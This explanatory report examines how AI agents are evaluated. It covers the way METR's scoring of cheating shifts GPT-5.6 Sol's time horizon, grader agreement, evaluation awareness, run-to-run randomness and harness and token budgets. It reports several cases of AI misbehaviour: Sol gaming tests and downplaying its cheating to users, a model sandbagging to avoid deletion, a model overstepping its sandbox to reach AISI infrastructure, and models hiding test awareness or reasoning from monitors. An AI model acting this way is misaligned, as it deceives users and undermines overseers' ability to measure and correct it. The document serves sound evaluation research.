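On METR's curve, these differences in success rate produce much larger differences in time horizon. If every task were 12 hours long and the curve had the earlier example's slope of 0.6, a 30% success rate would imply a horizon of about 4.5 hours, 50% would imply 12 hours and 70% would imply 32 hours. With half that slope, the same three rates would imply horizons of 1.7, 12 and 85 hours.

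With Sol, the scoring rule probably changed the slope as well. When METR counts cheating as success, the agent passes many more of the long tasks, so the fitted curve falls to 50% only at a length far beyond that of any task. When METR discards the cheating runs, it has no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR's bootstrap applies the same scoring rule to every draw, so the published intervals do not show how much an estimate would change under another rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours around the 11.3-hour estimate shows only how much the figure might change with other tasks.

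The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Counting cheating as failure suits a claim about what the agent will do, because a user who asks for a library to be repaired still has a broken one if the agent alters the test instead. But it may understate what the model can do, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

Discarding the cheating runs avoids that error but assumes that, on any given task, the agent would have succeeded as often in those runs without cheating as it did in its other runs. Agents may be more likely to cheat when their honest attempts are going badly. Discarding would then remove mostly runs that would have failed, making the success rate too high. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it did not do, although finding a hole in a test can take skill.

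If METR's reviewers found all the cheating, Sol's real ability probably lies between the first and third results. If they missed some, even 11.3 hours may be too high. An evaluator could narrow the range by repairing the faulty tasks and running the agent again. That would take more time, and a fair comparison with older models would require running them on the repaired tasks too.

The scoring rule had already affected the result for GPT-5.4, which METR added in April 2026. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. This is an AI-generated news item, so its figures deserve less trust than METR's own report on Sol. If they are right, the rule changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with about 24 or more for Sol. Sol's results were closer to the limit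 of the suite, where a few verdicts on long tasks can change the horizon greatly, so the larger factor does not imply that Sol cheated ten times as often.

### What a second grader would need

To check whether Sol's runs yield 11.3 hours when graded again, another team would need METR's scoring rule in writing, and METR would need to have set that rule before seeing the results. METR did have a standard rule, which is a good reason to prefer 11.3 hours to the other two figures when comparing Sol with earlier models. An evaluator that chose its rule afterwards could have made Sol look either mediocre or astonishing. But "count cheating as failure" doesn't specify what counts as cheating, so the second team would also need to know how METR decides doubtful cases, such as the maintainers' fix in the forgotten folder.

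The team would also need full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, even though it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning. In another AISI test, monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that also read its reasoning. A grader who has only the actions and the closing message may therefore pass runs that a grader with the full transcript would fail.

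The developer controls access to that reasoning. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning for Sol. It gave AISI full access for Sol but not for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so AISI had less evidence about the older models. METR could not publish its transcripts without exposing the private tasks. It could show the transcripts to a second evaluator in confidence, though it might need OpenAI's permission to include the raw reasoning.

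Even complete transcripts do not settle every case. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the model may have misunderstood the rules.

Finally, somebody would have to measure how well the graders agree. In its account of the review, METR doesn't say how often its reviewers independently reach the same verdict. The simplest measure, the percentage of runs on which two graders agree, can mislead when cheating is rare. Suppose two graders read the same 100 transcripts. They agree that 90 are honest and 2 are cheating, but disagree about the other 8, of which each grader calls 4 cheating. They agree on 92% of the runs, and each grader calls 6 runs cheating. Two graders who each picked 6 runs at random to call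 cheating would still agree on about 89% of the runs, on average.

A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For these two graders, kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which is poor. Of the 10 runs that at least one grader called cheating, both graders called only 2 cheating.

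Kappa weights every disagreement equally, but some verdicts affect a horizon much more than others. In the example of 20 runs, suppose a second grader accepts 2 of the 8 cheating runs as legitimate shortcuts. The success rate under METR's usual rule rises from 30% to 40%, and with a slope of 0.6 the horizon rises from 4.5 hours to 7.5. Evaluators could show this effect by recalculating the horizon from each grader's verdicts and reporting both results.

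A second team of graders should also read a random sample of the runs that METR did not flag, because a cheating run that METR's search missed is still counted as a success. Regrading only the flagged runs would check how METR judged those runs, but not whether its search missed others.

AISI has done part of this work for its own monitor, a language model that labels whole transcripts and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it misses by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. This test can't reveal kinds of cheating that both the people and the monitor miss, and AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

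### Prompts and task wording

METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

The wording of the instructions can change both what the agent does and what the grader counts as cheating. An instruction not to look for the hidden tests will probably stop some agents from looking. Using the maintainers' fix is clearly cheating if the instructions explicitly ban it, but may not be if they don't mention it. A stricter prompt could therefore reduce the behaviour while increasing the share of it that counts as cheating, so the reported rate could rise or fall.

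Sol may be especially sensitive to the wording of instructions. OpenAI attributes much of Sol's misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. As Transformer puts it, Sol assumes that it may do whatever the user has not explicitly forbidden. METR's tasks probably leave many shortcuts unforbidden, because the task writers could not foresee them all.

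Impossible tasks can also push a model to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no agent could solve it. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, and set off a security alarm. A single broken task can therefore add cheating runs that are weak evidence of how the model behaves when an honest solution exists.

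An evaluator could measure these effects by running the same model on the same tasks with several versions of the instructions, then giving the transcripts to graders who don't know which version the model received. Without such an experiment, METR's finding that Sol cheated more than other models can't be assumed to hold beyond METR's tasks and harness, because the ranking might differ under another setup.

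### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

A score also becomes hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. It might deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

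Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes models that reason about what "the grader" wants and search for files with names such as grader.py. In those cases, awareness of the test leads directly to attempts to cheat.

METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment too. This is unsurprising with tasks as tidy as METR's, and it makes the score misleading only if recognizing the evaluation changes the model's effort or methods.

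Most published figures measure only how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and they vary widely depending on what the evaluator counts as recognition. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation (a test of how a model behaves rather than what it can do) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate might mean that Sol is less aware of the tests or just that it shows its awareness less.

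Results for Claude Opus 4.6 make the second explanation plausible. IAPS reports that when AISI tested the model, it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed awareness in 11%. Disclosure fell even though recognition rose, so Sol's 16% may be a poor measure of how often Sol knew it was being tested.

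AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), produced a much higher figure. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic applied a stricter measure to the same model and found evidence inside it, in 43% of audit transcripts, that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice.

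None of these percentages measures how much awareness of being tested changes a model's success rate. A model could suspect a test in 96% of runs and still do its best in all of them. If a model recognised only one test in fifty but sandbagged on exactly those, its horizon could fall noticeably if they were among the longest tasks. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

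Researchers can measure the effect of test awareness by increasing or reducing it. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This is good evidence that awareness can make a model look better behaved than it is, but it doesn't show whether awareness affects measured ability. To learn whether awareness distorts a time horizon, an evaluator would have to run the same long tasks with and without awareness and compare the success rates.

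Apollo tested Sol more directly for deliberate underperformance by giving it a reason to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. That is reassuring about this form of sandbagging, but answering questions is very different from working for hours on a software project. In another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that adapts its behaviour to a mistaken idea of the test could score higher or lower as a result, and the evaluator would have trouble predicting which.

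OpenAI calls reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the work "metagaming". It had a second model search Sol's reasoning for metagaming, and found more than in GPT-5.5's on a set of alignment tests, particularly on impossible coding tasks, but very little in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI suggests treating a test that provokes metagaming much like a contaminated one. The second model also rated how badly metagaming undermined each test, but OpenAI acknowledges that these ratings depend on interpreting the reasoning and do not establish cause.

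All these methods rely heavily on what models write down, which may become less informative. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer such faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If Sol's successor appears to cheat less, evaluators will need to find out whether it is cheating less or hiding it better. They could add transcripts with known, well-hidden cheating to the ones under review and count how many their reviewers catch.

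## Sixty thousand repeated runs of coding agents

METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol came from scoring the same runs in different ways. An evaluator can instead keep the scoring fixed and run the agent again, which shows how much a score changes by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures this using 60,000 runs.

The researchers combined three openly available models with two harnesses to make six agents, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where a program checks each repair. In each round, an agent attempted every task once. Each agent did ten rounds at its model's recommended temperature and ten at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, a model should always produce the most probable token, so every round should in theory give the same result.

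The rounds differed at both settings. The table gives each agent's average success rate, followed by the standard deviation across its ten rounds in percentage points:

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
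| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each set of ten rounds, the best score was between 2.2 and 6.0 points above the worst. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its recommended temperature. Most papers report a single round, so a researcher could have published either figure. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance alone.

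The harness made a much bigger difference to Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The harnesses also had different limits, of 500 and 100 tool calls, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why identical runs differ

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process requests from several users together, and the number of requests can change the order of additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces.

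At temperature zero, the spread between rounds was larger for four of the six agents and no smaller for the other two. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so some of those increases may be due to chance. But temperature zero clearly changed what the test measured, since DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower setting.

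Once two runs differ by one token, the model continues each from different text. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, the first difference typically came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of the run.

In one example at temperature zero, two runs attempted to change how programs step through the pages of a list in Django, a web framework. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The second searched a whole directory, saw more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

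The example shows that a trivial change of wording can decide an outcome, but not how often this happens. Two runs can phrase a plan differently and still write the same repair. Bjarnason and colleagues measured when the text first differed, which may be long before any difference that affects the result.

The environment also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources: ambiguous instructions, slow or failing online services, timeouts, retries and scorers that accept approximate matches. Differences between teams' machines can add more, but Bjarnason and colleagues could not measure this effect because one team did all the runs.

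### Whether longer tasks are less repeatable

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, because early differences have more time to grow. This seems only partly right. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. Suppose an agent solves the short version of a task 95% of the time, a longer version 50% and a very long version 5%. The variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.25 and then falls back to about 0.05, because an agent that nearly always fails has the same result on nearly every run.

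The evidence on how success falls with task length fits this picture. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a geometric decline was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as expected if every step carried the same risk of failure. The other eight followed a threshold pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsing. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that variance grows with task length, especially for the strongest models. But they measure how much success rates differ between tasks, which is little evidence of whether a second run of the same task would match the first.

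### Error bars and numbers of runs

An evaluator can use the variance within each task to calculate how much a score should vary between rounds. Suppose this variance, *p*(1 − *p*), averages 0.1 over the 500 tasks. The variance of a one-round score is then 0.1 / 500 = 0.0002. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. This is close to the median standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed across their twelve sets of rounds.

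To compare two systems after one round each, the evaluator adds the two variances. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0002 + 0.0002) = 0.02, or 2 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.9 points. A 3-point gap between the systems could therefore easily be chance. With ten runs per task for each system, both variances fall by a factor of ten and the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points.

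A margin of 1.2 points doesn't mean that the evaluator will usually detect a true difference of 1.2 points. By chance, the observed difference will fall below the true one about half the time. Evaluators who want an 80% chance of detecting a difference can use this formula for the number of rounds per system:

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *Δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between rounds and *Δ* is the true difference. If *σ* is 1.5 points, it takes 2 rounds of each system to detect a 5-point difference, 9 to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds.

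These numbers depend on the test and the agent. If an agent solves 95% of the 500 tasks, its average within-task variance is at most 0.0475, so the standard deviation between rounds is at most about 1 point. But the score differences between such agents are usually small too.

The variation can also be much larger when testing a method for producing agents. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically improve an agent's harness and may produce a different harness on each run. Across nine papers on such methods, the median reported gain was 3.4 points. Detecting a gain of that size on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, would take 23 independent runs of each method, and detecting a gain of 1.2 points would take 181.

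### From these tasks to new ones

The margins of 3.9 and 1.2 points apply only to claims about those 500 tasks. Most people want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks outside the test, and the other system might have scored higher on a different 500. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls success on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and success on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It found that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

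Miller gives the variance of an average score when the evaluator wants to generalise:

Variance = (*B* + *W* / *T*) / *n*

*B* is the variance in the agent's success probability between tasks, *W* is the average variance within a task, *T* is the number of runs per task and *n* is the number of tasks. More runs per task reduce only the part that comes from *W*.

To extend the earlier example, suppose that both systems solve half of the tasks overall. The total variance of a single pass-or-fail result is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within-task variance accounts for 0.1 of this, which leaves 0.15 between tasks. Running both systems on the same tasks helps, because a task that is hard for both cancels out of the comparison. If the correlation between the two systems' success probabilities is 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, half of the between-task variance cancels. The 95% margins on the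 difference between the systems are then:

| Runs per task | Claim about these 500 tasks | Claim about similar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.4 points |

After ten runs per task, more runs would hardly improve the second claim, and the evaluator would need more tasks. An evaluator who treats 500 tasks run ten times each as 5,000 independent results will report too narrow a margin of error.

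Even 5.2 points may be too low, because the calculation assumes that the tasks are an independent random sample. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks, such as repairs to the same library. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. METR's bootstrap accounts for them by resampling whole families of tasks. No formula corrects for choosing tasks because a particular model does well on them.

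### Intraclass correlation

Researchers who want to know how much of the variation in their results comes from rerunning the agent can use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers widely use to check how reliable their measurements are. It's the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things measured:

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

In the example above, the ICC is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, so 40% of the variance in single results comes from chance differences between runs. The ICC would be 1 if every task gave the same result each time, and 0 if the tasks were equally difficult for the agent and all the variation were chance. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, the published averages and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.5.

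Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires reasoning, web searches and other tools. On its hardest level, GPT-4o solved 6.6% of questions with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 solved 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable, and they recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too.

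The published figures don't support that reading. The ICCs and between-question variances imply that the variance within questions was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was less consistent on a typical question. Its ICC was higher because the variance between questions grew even more, from 0.02 to 0.16. That variance grew because GPT-4o failed almost every question, whereas GPT-5 could solve some of them.

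The ICC can also be low for a dependable agent. If an agent solves every task in a test 95% of the time, its ICC is 0, because its success rate doesn't differ between tasks. Evaluators who report an ICC should therefore also report the within-task variance, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. A margin of error on the difference in accuracy is more useful than either for judging whether an improvement is real.

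*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) used the ICC to compare configurations of an agent instead of tasks. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the instructions, the use of reasoning, the requests to check the answer, the time limit and the model. This gave 432 configurations for each of four tasks, and they ran each configuration five times.

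In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs and not in others. The share ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another. All the unfinished runs had exceeded a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. Under a strict limit, a short delay can leave a run without a result, so longer limits might have reduced these shares.

Scores also varied when the same configuration was repeated. This accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores on the three tasks where using the specialist model was the right approach, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46.1%. These figures exclude runs in which the agent made no genuine attempt at the task. With all finished runs included, repetition accounted for 60.6%.

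The ICC of a single run was therefore 0.46. Averaging *n* runs raises it to:

*n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

For five runs this gives 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8, which is why Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five. But the number of runs needed depends on how different the configurations are. On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, nearly every configuration relied on the same specialist model and scored about the same. Telling them apart to the same standard would take 54 runs of each configuration. Five runs are enough when some agents receive a full recipe and others receive no help, but probably too few to compare two similar products.

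### What pass@1, pass@k and pass^k measure

Most of the scores so far are estimates of pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. One round gives a rough estimate of pass@1, and the average of ten rounds gives a better one. With repeated runs, an evaluator can also estimate pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts) and pass^k (success in all *k*). These figures, for two agents at their recommended temperatures, support different claims:

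| Measure | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% | How often one attempt will work |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% | How many tasks are within the agent's reach in five attempts |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% | How many tasks the agent will solve five times out of five |

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these figures by counting combinations of the runs they already had. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of its 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. All three runs succeed in 20 of these combinations, so pass^3 for this task is 17%. All three fail in 4 combinations, so pass@3 is 97%. The evaluator does this for every task and averages the results.

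DeepSWE-preview solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so its pass^5 and pass@5 can't be accurately calculated from its average success rate alone. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass^5 would be 0.5% and its pass@5 would be 88%, which are much further apart than the real figures.

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can generate five repairs and keep one that passes. Someone trying to break into a computer also knows when an attempt has worked, so pass@k is often the right measure for dangerous abilities. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k, because each failure affects a customer.

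### Consistency as one part of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents need more than a high average success rate. They draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. They define 12 measures and apply them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

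To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. With so few runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

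Consistency was low for all the models, and over 24 months overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy improved greatly. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The measure may also contribute, because it counts a model that fails every time as perfectly consistent.

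Their evidence comes from two tests, with one harness for each. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 tasks left in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, after they removed those with known errors. They set the temperature to zero where they could and warn that this may overstate reliability, though the coding experiment found no sign that temperature zero makes agents more consistent. It is still unknown whether reliability improves as slowly on tasks that take people days.

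### When each run is expensive

The 60,000 runs used about 25.6 billion tokens, even though the tasks were much shorter than the longest in METR's suite. Few evaluators could afford ten attempts at every task that takes a person a week, so most must choose the tasks where repeated runs would be most informative.

By Miller's formula, an evaluator who wants to generalise and has tasks to spare does better to run more tasks once each than to repeat a few. But long tasks are scarce, so the evaluator soon runs out of new ones and can then repeat just those with uncertain results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of the same agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, so all the pass-or-fail variation came from the other 16. An evaluator could run each task twice and spend the rest of the budget on those where the results differed, as long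 as each task still counted equally in the final average. This would miss some unstable tasks, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task gets the same result twice half the time.

Partial credit makes each run more informative. Khanal and colleagues split every task into three to six weighted parts. On software tasks, the average score of the ten models they tested fell from 0.90 for tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 for those of two hours or more, while on document processing it barely fell, from 0.74 to 0.71. Such scores can distinguish between two agents that both fail a long task. But because they measure progress, an agent that completes most of a repair may score well and still leave the calendar library broken.

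For some questions, an evaluator can reuse old runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tests rules for stopping an agent that has probably finished its work. Such a rule only cuts a run short, so the researchers could apply it to recorded runs and compare each run with its own shortened version. This comparison needed 56 tasks to detect a 2-point change in the success rate, while fresh runs would have needed 1,184 tasks, or 296 with eight runs each. The method doesn't work for a new model or prompt, which changes what the agent does from the start.

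Other researchers try to save money by running less of the test. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops each run partway and predicts how it would have ended, which could save a lot on long tasks but adds prediction error. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running 60 of 296 coding tasks cut the cost for one model from $114 to $20 and gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full result. That one close match is weak evidence that 60 tasks are enough, since a random sample of that size could easily be off by 5 points.

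Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how much of a test an evaluator must run to reach the same conclusion as the full test about which of two agents is better. The evaluator could leave up to a quarter of comparisons unresolved but could get only a few wrong. Meeting these limits required 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 25% in τ-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. Leaving a close comparison unresolved is more honest than naming a winner, and an evaluator with little money can always do it. However, Huang treats the full test's result as correct, and running the full test again might reverse it.

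Some questions still need only a few runs. Running each agent twice on 500 tasks is usually enough to detect a 5-point difference between agents. On a single long task, one legitimate success shows that the agent can do it, but gives little evidence of how often. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 55%, because an agent with that rate would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time.

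Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested how reliably a few runs can distinguish agents on one task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Distinguishing two agents that use the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

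Keeping the best of three attempts nevertheless reliably produced a better program than a single attempt, as long as the evaluator first threw out runs that had broken the task's rules on data. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke these rules, but they included the seven highest scores.

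## OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators on harness and budget

Devstral-2's score on coding tasks depended far more on its harness than on chance, so advice on which harness to use can change a result considerably. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advised outside evaluators on how to choose the harness and the budget.

The advice starts from the claim that the evaluator wants to support:

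| Claim | Question | Setup that OpenAI recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable performance | Can the model do this? | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably be expected to use |
| Comparison | Does one model do better than another under equal conditions? | The same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with one shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen in advance |
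| Strength of safeguards | Can an attacker get past the model's protections? | The strongest credible attack, including any harness the attacker would build, within a set budget |

An evaluator who asks whether GPT-5.5 can repair the calendar library at all should give it everything a skilled user would. To find out whether it repairs libraries better than a rival model, the evaluator should give both the same harness and budget, even if this lowers both scores. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon test as a good example of a fixed setup.

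OpenAI leaves open how to choose a harness for tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. The harness can affect these results too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether agents follow a bank's conduct rules, tested four models in five harnesses. One of them, a Qwen model, complied most often of the four (93.6%) when the harness included a reviewer, and least often (82.1%) when the model could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. The margins of error of models ranked next to each other overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

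### Compaction and budget

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long run produces more than that. Some harnesses end the run when the text no longer fits. Others use compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the run and the harness replaces that part with the summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set their harness to do this whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A good summary keeps what the agent will need later, such as a password it found in the first hour of a network attack.

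OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction than without it on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the agent has to break into and move through over many steps. OpenAI concludes that a harness without compaction will understate what some models can do.

OpenAI reports that, on a cyber range AISI built, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that scores were still rising at the higher limit.

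The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. With 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

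The 59% gain is probably relative, like a rise from 10 steps to 16, though OpenAI doesn't specify. A gain of 59 percentage points would be 19 steps, which is more than Opus 4.6 completed in total. The figure is also the largest gain among several models, so a typical gain would be smaller, and AISI ran some models only five times at the higher budget.

AISI's other results support the general point. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with the security firm Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. That is about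 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

A small budget also distorts time horizons, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. On shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the time-horizon trend among models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May.

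More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models the same simple harness and compared results at the usual budget for each benchmark with results at a higher one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
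| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two small gains on software are weak evidence of a limit, because the usual budgets were already large and the higher budgets were less than twice their size. On HealthBench, scores barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

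The feedback a harness gives an agent also affects its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer added 25 points if they got feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 if they didn't. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would do in practice should ask whether a real user would get such feedback. It is available to someone breaking into a computer but often not to someone asking a difficult research question.

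### The case for following a developer's advice

If an evaluator uses a poor setup and reports that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, governments and companies may prepare for a weaker model than the one attackers will use. OpenAI calls such an avoidable underestimate a measurement failure. When scores are still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can afford, OpenAI advises reporting the result as a lower bound.

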